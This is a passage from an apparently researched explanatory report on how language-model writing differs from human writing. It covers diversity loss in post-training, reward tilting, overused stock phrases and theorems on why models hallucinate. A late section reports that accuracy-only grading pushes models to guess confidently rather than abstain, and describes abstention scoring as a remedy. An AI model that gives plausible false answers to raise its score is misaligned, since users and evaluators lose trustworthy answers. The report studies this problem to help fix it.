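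Two random samples of human text differ a little by chance, so Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of 600 human texts and calculated the MMD between them. The squared MMD stayed below about 0.0025 in every register. All seven models were farther than that from human text in all five registers, even when given up to three human examples. This comparison shows how much of the distance could be due to chance, which a MAUVE score of, say, 0.94 does not show on its own.

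The models' ranking depended on the register. Qwen models were closest to people in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B was closest in research papers and how-to articles. An average over all five registers would have hidden these differences. Relative to the human baseline, the gap was much larger for conversation than for how-to articles. All the models' conversations were more informational and less personally involved than real ones. Larger models weren't consistently closer to human text. When the researchers reworded the prompts for conversation, the distances changed but the ranking stayed the same.

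The compared texts also have to be similar in length, since many statistics change with it. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiment, shortening human texts moved them away from other human texts in the clustering. Nieth and colleagues cut all texts to between 400 and 440 tokens, the shortest length at which their feature counts are stable.

The reference collection may also contain machine text. Suppose 20% of its texts came from the model being tested. In the example with two clusters, the reference would shift from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.58, 0.42), and its total variation distance from the model would fall from 0.40 to 0.32, a 20% drop, even though the model had not changed. If the machine text came from a different model, the comparison would favor models that produce similar text to that one.

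Texts that a person wrote and a model then edited are harder to classify. Some detection datasets give these "machine-polished" texts a separate label, but ordinary collections of recent articles don't. Nieth and colleagues avoided the problem by using only datasets from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But these texts can't show how people write now. If human writing has changed since then, a model that matched current usage perfectly would still appear to differ from people.

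## How far is the writing of today's assistants from human writing, and why?

Current assistants use a wide range of words, and in ordinary chat they rarely get stuck repeating the same text, as GPT-2 did. Their writing still differs measurably from human writing, largely because their answers are so similar to one another. Some developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, and comparing these copies shows that most of the similarity arises in post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

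### Varied words, repeated openings

For SlopBench, Roongta and colleagues wrote 112 tasks for email, essays, social posts and workplace chat, such as declining to give a discount or announcing a launch. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 19,928 texts. SlopBench scores how far the texts exceed the requested length, how often a model reuses an opening, how similar its paragraphs are in length, and how often it uses any of seventeen stock constructions.

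For the openings, the researchers compared the first five words of a model's answers to the same task. If $p$ is the share of answers with the most common opening, averaged over tasks, and $N$ is the number of answers per task (usually ten), the score is

$$T=100\times\frac{p-1/N}{1-1/N}$$

Subtracting $1/N$ makes the score zero when all the openings differ. Scores ranged from 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91.2 for Mistral Large, with a median of 48.7. DeepSeek V4 Pro used its most common opening in about three answers out of ten, a typical model in five, and Mistral Large in nine.

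Some of this repetition is normal. The most common opening in emails was usually a greeting such as "Hi Carol", which a person would also write. But removing greetings and headings lowered the scores by only 1.2 to 8.7 points. SlopBench has no human score for openings because nobody asked ten people to write the same email. We therefore don't know how much of the remaining repetition is excessive.

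The same models used more varied vocabularies than people. Roongta and colleagues calculated MTLD, the length-corrected measure of lexical diversity, for 120 texts per model in each domain. In all 72 combinations of model and domain, the average MTLD was higher than in a collection of similar human texts written before ChatGPT. The researchers had considered treating low diversity as a sign of bad writing, but decided against it.

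They caution that text length may explain part of the gap, which was widest where the human texts were shortest. Their MTLD calculation needs at least 20 words, so only the longer tweets and chat messages got a score. Emails allow the fairest comparison, since the human and model texts were of similar length. Human emails averaged 101.5. Among the models, GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest average, at 107.3, and Grok 4.5 had the highest, at 149.8.

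Decoding partly explains why this looks like the reverse of the 2019 finding that models use too few different words. The model that Welleck and colleagues trained used fewer different tokens than people did when it was decoded greedily, but more when it was decoded with nucleus sampling. The measures also differ, because the 2019 count pooled all the passages, while MTLD is calculated for each text separately. A model that used the same fifty unusual words in every email could still get a high MTLD.

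### What each training stage does to variety

A model can also vary its words while writing much the same thing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models answer each prompt 16 times, across 15 kinds of task from summaries to mathematics. They measured variety in wording with EAD, the version of distinct-n that corrects for length, and variety in content by the average distance between the answers' embeddings. On story prompts, the wording score rose from 0.23 for the pretrained model to 0.80 for the final reasoning model, while the content score fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

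Olmo 3's developers trained three lines of models from the same pretrained model. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of content, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
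| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think models learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, and this training removed most of their variety. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from more sources. They regained some variety, but preference training then removed it. The RL-Zero models skipped both fine-tuning on examples and preference training, and kept nearly all their variety. But a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for the final Think and Instruct models.

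The same method can therefore remove much or little variety, depending on the training data and on how much variety earlier stages have left. Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning itself reduced variety. With reasoning switched off, the Think models became less accurate and generally no more varied.

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements.

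These figures compare models with their own pretrained version, which may itself write differently from people. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared model fiction with human fiction at every stage of training. They cut 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker* at four points, had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue each one five times, and compared the continuations with the original text.

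| Text | Distance from human style | Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | Unevenness of topic shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 1 | 0.105 |
| Pretrained model | 0.24 | 6.03 | 0.096 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.089 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.081 |

The distance is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which Nieth and colleagues also used, but here it is calculated from style embeddings. The last column measures how much the jumps in meaning between consecutive sentences vary in size. A story that stays on one scene and then cuts to another scores high.

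The pretrained model didn't imitate the human authors well either. Its style varied six times as much as theirs, and its distance from human writing is low partly because such a wide range of styles overlaps with theirs. Post-training reduced the variation to below the human level.

The emotional content changed in a similar way. A classifier labeled about 20% of the human sentences as conflict, compared with 47% of the pretrained model's and 7.5% of the final model's. For surprise and curiosity, the shares were 21%, 33% and 13%. Post-training overshot the human rates, but the final model was still closer to them than the pretrained model was, except on neutral sentences, where the two were about equally far off. Li and colleagues write that the final model ended up further from human writing on these counts, which their own percentages contradict.

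"Half the human variation" compares one model with the magazine's many contributors, and a single author would presumably vary less than all of them together. Many authors are still the right comparison if many people write with the same assistant. The final model also used nearly the same style whatever it was continuing. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with stories from writing workshops and from a public website, the style distance between the human collections reached 0.61, while the largest distance between the final model's continuations of them was 0.01.

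The prompt also changes at the first step in the table, because the pretrained model received only the story, while the later versions were also told to continue it. In three other model families, the instruction-tuned version again wrote with less emotion and shifted topics more evenly than the pretrained one, but style narrowed less consistently.

Perplexity also shows the change, because a model that matched human text would have about the same perplexity on it as on its own text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on conversations from sources such as Reddit and chatbot logs. The pretrained models had nearly the same perplexity on people's messages as on their own. Their post-trained versions had very low perplexity on their own messages and much higher perplexity on people's. On three of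 the collections, the pretrained models also had MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97, while the post-trained versions scored much lower.

The post-trained models had to play the user in this test, a role they weren't trained for, so the gap could be different for their ordinary answers. The messages were also fairly short, and Cao and colleagues found that even pretrained models drift away from human text in longer passages.

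The effect of post-training may be growing. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict people's responses in psychology experiments. This is a test of behavior and gives little evidence about prose style. Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the average effect of instruction tuning grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the pretrained models got better at predicting people.

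### Why rewards narrow the output

Training with rewards usually includes a penalty for moving far from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. The training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the response $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Collecting the terms turns this into

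$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to one and doesn't depend on the model being trained. Since KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise, the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Training with this objective therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

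Suppose two phrasings are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and $\beta=0.05$. The odds of the higher-reward phrasing are multiplied by $e^{0.1/0.05}=e^2\approx7.4$, so the two end up with probabilities of about 88% and 12%. With $\beta=0.02$, the split would be more than 99 to 1. A rare phrase can also become much more common. If the reference model uses a phrase 1% of the time, and the phrase has a reward of 1.0 while every alternative has 0.9, its share rises to about 7% at $\beta=0.05$.

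Huang and colleagues derive the optimum for a penalty that uses KL divergence in the other direction. In the first example, this optimum is 81% and 19%, so the narrowing is milder but still large for such a small difference in reward. Under both penalties, responses with the same reward keep their original proportions.

DPO has the same optimum $\pi^*$, but trains on pairs of better and worse responses instead of separate reward scores. The formula doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward and narrows a model by training it on narrow examples. It also doesn't apply to Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, which had no KL penalty. Without a penalty, all the probability would eventually go to the responses with the highest reward.

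Random noise in training can make a model's responses less varied even when they all earn the same reward, as Huang and colleagues showed in October 2026. In their simplest case, a model repeatedly samples its own responses and trains on them, with the same reward for every response. The average update is zero, but each actual update depends on which responses were sampled. Suppose a model uses two phrasings equally often and an update moves it to 60 and 40 percent, with either phrasing equally likely to gain. The average probability of each phrasing is still 50%, but the entropy has fallen from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. The next update might lead back to 50 and 50 or on to 70 and 30. The entropy rises to 0.693 in the first case and falls to 0.611 in the second, and the average of the two is 0.652, which is below 0.673.

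The theorem states that the expected entropy after an update is no higher than before, and strictly lower if the update is random. It assumes that entropy, as a function of the model's parameters, is concave (its graph curves downward) along every possible update. Real networks don't always meet this condition. For example, if a single softmax score controls the choice between two phrasings, the condition holds only while neither has a probability above about 82%. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the decline, so we can't tell from it how much of an assistant's lost variety is due to noise.

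The result holds even when training doesn't reward common responses. For example, it holds when training penalizes every sampled response equally, although this lowers the probability of common responses most often.

### Habits that depend on the model and the genre

Rewards can turn a phrase into a habit only if text containing it scores higher, and there is some evidence that this happens with one well-known habit. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did, although the human rate comes from only 38 occurrences. The researchers then reordered the sentences to "Y, not X" and had five reward models score both versions. Three of the five scored the original higher in 73% to 78% of the comparisons without a tie, even when both versions had the same ratings for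 general quality. Another reward model, InternLM2, tended to score the reordered version higher.

The evidence from training is mixed. In open models, Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin construction became more common after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO. But ten of the twelve model versions still used it at most about half as often as people did. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found no such rise for the English "rather than" in Tülu 3, an open model that Peng and colleagues also tested. So training on public data hasn't reproduced the heavy use in commercial models, whose developers keep their data secret.

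Zamaraeva and colleagues gave models the titles and abstracts of language research papers from 2019 and had them write the papers. The table gives the uses per 1,000 words.

| Writer | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors, 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

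The Claude models wrote fewer papers, so small differences between them and the GPT models mean little. The jump between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large for the number of papers to matter. One phrase can also become less common while a related phrase becomes more common. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers in response to a review, "rather than" fell slightly, but "X, not Y" rose to 1.77.

Published papers also use "rather than" more often than they did, with the rate rising from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. Many of the recent authors probably had help from a model. The Claude models do not use the phrase significantly more than the 2026 papers do, so a developer who took recent papers as the human reference would miss the models' overuse of it.

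The gap between models and people also varies by genre. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted "not X but Y" and similar corrections in texts by three sizes of Claude. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, the models used them less often than people did, at 1.3 compared with 8.2. The other five genres with a human reference showed no clear difference. Most genres had only about 20 short model texts, and Boggia calls the two results suggestive because neither would remain significant after correcting for the number of genres tested.

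The counts may also be misleading. In a hand-labeled Italian sample, 82% of the software's matches in model text were real corrections, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the same percentages held for the English version, and ignoring cases it missed, the true rates would be about 27 for the models and 2.5 for people in speeches, and about 1.1 and 1.4 in informal answers. The models' excess in speeches would then be much larger than it appears, and their shortfall in informal answers would almost disappear.

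Once a marker becomes widely known as a sign of AI writing, models can use it less often than people do. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a September analysis by the search-marketing firm Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did in web articles from before ChatGPT. In SlopBench, however, every model used more em dashes than people did. SlopBench didn't include Astra, and its human emails, tweets, blog posts and chat messages contained almost no em dashes, so the choice of human text probably explains part of the disagreement.

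A developer can also make a habit appear at a target rate. Boggia trained an adapter, a small add-on to a model, that removed nearly all the corrections from the model's Italian text. Running the adapter at reduced strength brought the rate of corrections back up to the human level.

### Keeping the pretrained model's variety

Adjusting phrases one by one doesn't restore variety of content. Energy-based fine-tuning is meant to match its training examples more broadly, but its target is only as varied as those examples. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) instead tried to keep the range of topics a model learns in pretraining.

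They first examined how models lose this range during supervised fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned models on stories covering fewer topics, the models wrote about fewer topics, and in another experiment, models fine-tuned on more examples wrote less varied text. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the instruction-tuned versions, the larger models wrote less varied stories.

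Their method, annotation-anchored training, separates what a response is about from how it is written:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $z$ a short annotation that lists features such as the topic, location and characters. $R$ is the distribution of annotations, which the model should keep from pretraining, and $Q$ is the way of answering, which it should learn from fine-tuning. Training and use then work as follows:

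1. During pretraining, software puts an annotation before each section of a document, and the model learns to predict both.
2. During fine-tuning, the model sees an annotation before each example answer, but the loss covers only the answer. Training therefore doesn't directly push the model towards the narrower range of topics in the examples.
3. In use, the model first writes an annotation and then an answer that fits it. The user sees only the answer.

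One annotation for a story beginning "Once upon a time" gave Baghdad as the location and named "Mir Hussein", who then appeared as a character.

To measure variety, a language model labeled eight features of each story, including the main character's name and the genre, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the average was 8.56 after ordinary pretraining, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method, which closes about 85% of the gap between the first two. Average accuracy on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, at 62.3% compared with 62.4%. When the trained model answered without the annotation, its variety dropped to 7.01, so most of the gain comes from choosing a topic first.

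Springer and colleagues tested only small models, and only supervised fine-tuning. A later training stage that uses rewards could narrow the annotations again. A developer also has to annotate the pretraining data, so the full method can't be applied to a finished model. The method aims to match the variety of the pretrained model, which can be far from the human level, as it was in the *New Yorker* test.

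Kang and colleagues paired existing models. A pretrained model writes several candidate messages, and an instruction-tuned model picks one without changing it. These tandem models had MAUVE scores almost identical to those of pretrained models and kept nearly as much variety, but they were built to imitate users. An assistant built this way would need the pretrained model to write at least one good answer, and the instruction-tuned model could reduce the variety again if it always picked the same kind.

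## What would matching human text guarantee about quality?

The quality guaranteed by matching human text depends on what the model matches. If it produces every possible text exactly as often as people do, its text will have the same average quality as human text. Weaker kinds of match include sharing some statistics with human text, such as word frequencies, and predicting each next token almost as well as possible. These guarantee much less, and for long texts they may guarantee nothing.

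### Matching some statistics

Text can match human word frequencies and still be gibberish. If we draw words at random from a large collection of human text, each independently of the others, a long enough sample has the same Zipf curve as the collection. But if 5% of the words are "the", then one in 400 word pairs is "the the", which people almost never write.

Text can match human word counts and still be ungrammatical. The 13 words of the cat sentence can be arranged in about 32 million different orders, all with the same type-token ratio, word entropy and Zipf curve, but hardly any of them are grammatical English.

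Matching statistics about word order helps, but it doesn't guarantee correct text. A trigram model can reproduce how often each run of three words occurs in its training text, but it predicts each word from only the two before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the last two words are "out of" in both cases. If the two beginnings are equally common, the model gets at least half of the endings wrong, whatever probabilities it assigns.

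Different distributions can have the same averages. Suppose people write two good texts equally often, one with no repeated phrases and one with two. A model that always writes the same nonsense, with one repeated phrase, would match their average of one repeated phrase per text. For this reason, *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* treats comparing averages as only a weak test of whether two distributions are the same.

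Matching more statistics rules out some bad models, but each average that has to match removes at most one degree of freedom from the distribution, and methods such as energy-based fine-tuning match far fewer statistics than there are possible texts. Matching the frequency of every possible text would always determine the distribution completely. This is practical for texts of a single token, and with these statistics the loss that Jelassi and colleagues use becomes the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the human ones, but for essays it would require the frequency of every possible essay.

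### Matching the whole distribution

Let $s(x)$ be any score between 0 and 1 for the quality of a text $x$. The difference between the average human score and the average model score is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[s]-\mathbb{E}_Q[s]=\sum_x s(x)\,\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)$$

This sum is largest if the score is 1 for every text that people write more often than the model does, and 0 for every other text. It then equals the total amount by which $P$ exceeds $Q$ on those texts. Since both distributions sum to one, $Q$ exceeds $P$ by the same total on the other texts. Each total is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the total variation distance. Swapping the two distributions gives the same limit in the other direction, so

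$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[s]-\mathbb{E}_Q[s]\big|\le D_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)$$

The earlier example with two good answers and one piece of gibberish illustrates the limit. If each good answer scores 1 and the gibberish scores 0, people average 0.98. Model B, which writes gibberish half the time, averages 0.50. The difference of 0.48 equals its total variation distance from people. Model A nearly always writes the same good answer, so its distance is 0.49, but it averages 0.99, slightly better than people. A small distance therefore guarantees a small difference in quality, but the difference can also be small when the distance is large.

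If the distance is zero, the model's average score equals the human average. The spread of scores also matches, because "scores at least 0.9" is itself a score of 1 or 0, and its average is the share of answers that reach 0.9. If 10% of human answers are excellent and 15% are useless, the same is true of the model's answers. This holds for every score, including ones nobody has thought of, which is the best argument for using the whole distribution as the target.

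The guarantee covers only the setting in which people wrote the texts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. People almost never begin a text this way, so a model could continue it in any way and still match human text almost perfectly on average.

The score also has to depend on the text alone. A person who writes "I had a tuna sandwich for lunch" usually did, but the same sentence from a model is false. Kalai and colleagues describe a related problem in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Nobody could recognize that error from the question and answer alone.

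Within its setting, a perfect match reproduces human faults at the human rate. If 3% of people's answers to a question repeat a myth, 3% of the model's answers do too. Kalai and Vempala cite Lin, Hilton and Evans, who call false statements that a model copies from its training text "imitative falsehoods". Post-training reduces some of them, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but this moves the model away from human text. People who begin a text carelessly probably tend to continue carelessly, and a model that matched them would too.

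### Nearly matching the next token

No model matches human text exactly, so the size of the remaining error matters. If a model's average loss is 0.01 nats per token above the minimum (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), its perplexity is 1% above the minimum. The KL divergence adds up over a passage, so for 1,000 tokens it is 10 nats.

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on the total variation distance:

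$$D_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The table applies it to a gap of 0.01 nats per token.

| Length in tokens | KL divergence | Limit on total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.24 |

Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit for texts of 200 tokens or more. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a limit below 1 at any length, but for 1,000 tokens that limit is 0.99998, which is no more useful. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the average quality of 1,000-token texts is within 0.1 of the human average only if the gap is at most 0.00002 nats per token. Developers couldn't confirm such a small gap, because they can measure a model's loss on human text but don't know the lowest possible loss.

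The text may still be good without this guarantee. Suppose every token is a choice between two equally good words. People pick each word half the time, while the model picks one of them 57% of the time. The gap is then about 0.01 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, people would pick the model's more likely word about 500 times and the model would pick it about 570 times, so a classifier could tell the two apart with about 99% accuracy. The total variation distance is about 0.97, even though the model's text is as good as the human text.

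By comparison, the earlier model has a KL divergence of only 0.51, even though it ruins 40% of its 500-token passages by getting stuck in a loop. The divergence measures how much probability is misplaced, but the effect on readers depends on which texts gain it.

### Facts that appear only once

A developer can't keep training a model until it matches human text exactly, partly because some facts appear too rarely in that text for the model to learn them. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2023 that this leads well-trained models to state falsehoods, even if every statement in their training text is true.

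Their example is a sentence about a person's lunch: "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". No rule determines whether such a sentence is true. Suppose half of the lunch reports in the training text appear exactly once. A classic estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good then implies that about half of the reports people write next will be new. A model that matches people in this respect must also produce new reports about half the time. The training text doesn't show which new reports are true, and almost all combinations of person, food, place and day are false, so about half of the model's lunch reports will be false.

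The theorem requires calibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if the average rate at which people make those statements equals that probability. Under the assumptions below, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$h\ge m-c-300\,\frac{F}{H}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $h$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, $m$ the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training documents $n$, and $c$ the model's calibration error. $F$ and $H$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007.

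The assumptions are strong:

- The documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change. Each contains at most one such statement, and all the statements are true.
- The model writes without a prompt.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- After training, every statement that was not in the training text is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity, and they also prove a weaker version for statements that are only roughly alike.

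Reality is probably worse than the first two assumptions suggest, though Kalai and Vempala concede that some real-world features, such as several facts in one document, might lower the minimum. They show that the bound is nearly the best possible by describing a calibrated procedure whose share of false statements is at most $m$. The procedure repeats training facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random, so it would be useless as a language model.

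Training pushes models towards calibration because miscalibration raises their loss. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling all of those probabilities down slightly would lower its loss.

The theorem doesn't cover arithmetic and other facts that follow from rules, or facts that appear many times in the training data. Most books and articles, for example, appear in several lists and web pages, so the theorem doesn't imply that models must invent references. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models invent them for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

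A model that perfectly matched truthful writers would state no falsehoods, but the theorem shows that a finite amount of text can't produce such a match for facts of this kind. In the lunch example, half of a calibrated model's statements are ones that nobody would make, so its total variation distance from people is about 0.5 or more. A model that repeated only the training facts would avoid the falsehoods, but its distance would still be about 0.5 because it would omit half of what people say.

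### The 2025 follow-up and replies

The 2023 theorem left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues included both in 2025, by comparing writing with the easier task of recognizing valid answers. Show a classifier a valid answer half the time and a random false one the other half. Any language model can act as this classifier by accepting the answers to which it gives a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of false answers. Then

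$$e\ge 2k-\frac{V}{E}-\delta$$

where $e$ is the share of the model's own answers that are false, $k$ the share of answers that it misclassifies, $V$ the number of valid answers, and $\delta$ its calibration error at that threshold.

Suppose a person's birthday is not in the training text. There are 364 false dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Assume that people who mention the birthday always give a date. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates accepts none of them, so it misclassifies every valid answer and $k$ is 0.5. Its calibration error is zero, so the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

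A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Its calibration error is 1, which makes the lower bound on errors negative, so the bound still holds. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI's summary for a general audience, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. But training on ordinary text does little to teach a model to abstain. Kalai and Vempala point out that people rarely begin a statement and then take it back because they don't know how it ends.

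*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues instead that fundamental limits and flawed data make some hallucination inevitable, and that badly designed tests make it worse. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the model has to answer. A model that may decline can avoid errors, but doing so makes it less useful.

Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, respond to a different theorem, under which every language model gives false answers to infinitely many inputs. They prove that the probability of such errors can still become negligible with enough good training data. But it may be impossible to get enough data for one-off facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

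Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration isn't enough for a model to avoid falsehoods. Under the regularity assumption, a model can reliably avoid them only if it never makes statements outside its training text. Each new statement has the same tiny chance of being true, so a model that makes new statements will almost certainly make false ones.

Such a model would also never discover anything, which suggests that regularity is the wrong assumption for science. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't confirm or rule out. If each statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model will produce an average of one falsehood per discovery there. At 10%, the average is nine.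 In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models made more discoveries when their training data had more facts that appeared only once, so the same feature of the data that leads to false birthdays can also be useful in research.

Miao and Kearns (2025) also found some direct evidence for the original theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which tested how hallucination depends on calibration and on facts seen once in training. The relationship generally held, but its strength varied so much between models and datasets that they didn't try to give exact coefficients. The theorem explains which facts a pretrained model will get wrong better than it predicts how often a finished assistant will err.

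### Better targets than the average writer

The total variation guarantee works for any group of writers, including selected experts, so a model that exactly matched good doctors' answers would have their average quality. Experts are the stronger target when quality varies a lot between writers and there are enough good examples. With few examples, the match may be so poor that the advantage disappears. Suppose average writers score 0.6 and experts score 0.9. A model at a distance of 0.05 from average writers is certain to score at least 0.55, while a model at a distance of 0.4 from the experts is only certain to score at least 0.5, although it may do much better.

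Experts also know things the model doesn't. A model that learns to write with their confidence but without their knowledge may invent more facts. Consistent with this, Kalai and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it.

Developers can also train a model to match ordinary writers, then generate several texts and keep the best one. If the quality scores of the model's texts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of four independent texts scores 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for a single text. This requires a judge who can recognize the best text and a model that doesn't write nearly the same text four times.

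The training target can be a **human distribution tilted by a reward**, in which every human probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, the same formula as in reward training. Suppose 50% of human answers are good, 40% mediocre and 10% bad, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the shares become 76%, 22% and 2%, and the average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.87. The good answers keep their frequencies relative to one another, and text that people would never write still has a probability of zero.

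This target suits advice, fiction and other writing where people can judge quality but software can't verify it. Its weakness is the reward, because even a slight preference for a stock phrase can make that phrase much more common, as in reward training. In practice, developers tilt an existing model rather than the human distribution, so they also start from the model's errors.

A tilt can also match a model's text to human text. Jelassi and colleagues show that if their method included a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best result would be a tilt of that model. The tilt would favor texts that bring the model's average features closer to those of human text, so no one would have to rate the texts.

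**Correctness.** Where software can test a program or check a proof, the human success rate is a poor target. If 30% of people's programs fail their tests, a model that matches people perfectly will also fail 30% of the time. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that frontier models have recently contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. A model that wrote mathematics exactly as people do would produce such a result about as rarely as they do.

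But training for correct answers can encourage guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so that answering raises its expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t=0.75$, the penalty is 3 points and the same guess is worth −2.6 points on average.

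*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of this work, tested four commercial models on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of the questions, but also reduced its correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. When the questions stated how wrong answers would be scored, a similar check improved the scores of all four models, even when errors carried no penalty.

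Correctness is also only part of quality. A program can pass every test and still be unreadable, which is a reason to combine a check of the answer with human examples of how to write it.

### Repetition in a contract, a song and a proof

These targets also differ in how much repetition they allow. A contract has to repeat its defined terms exactly. If it defines "the Equipment" and later mentions "the machinery", the parties may argue about whether these are the same thing. A penalty on repeated phrases would push the model to vary these terms. Contracts by experienced lawyers are a better target than average human prose, and software can check that each defined term is used consistently.

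Repetition is part of a song's form. Suppose a song of 240 tokens has a 40-token chorus that occurs three times, and nothing else repeats. Its seq-rep-4 is 0.31, about 50 times the value for the human Wikipedia passages and not far below the 0.44 of the model that kept getting stuck in loops. It should be compared with other songs, preferably ones that listeners like. But the score hardly distinguishes a chorus that returns after each verse from one that occurs three times in a row.

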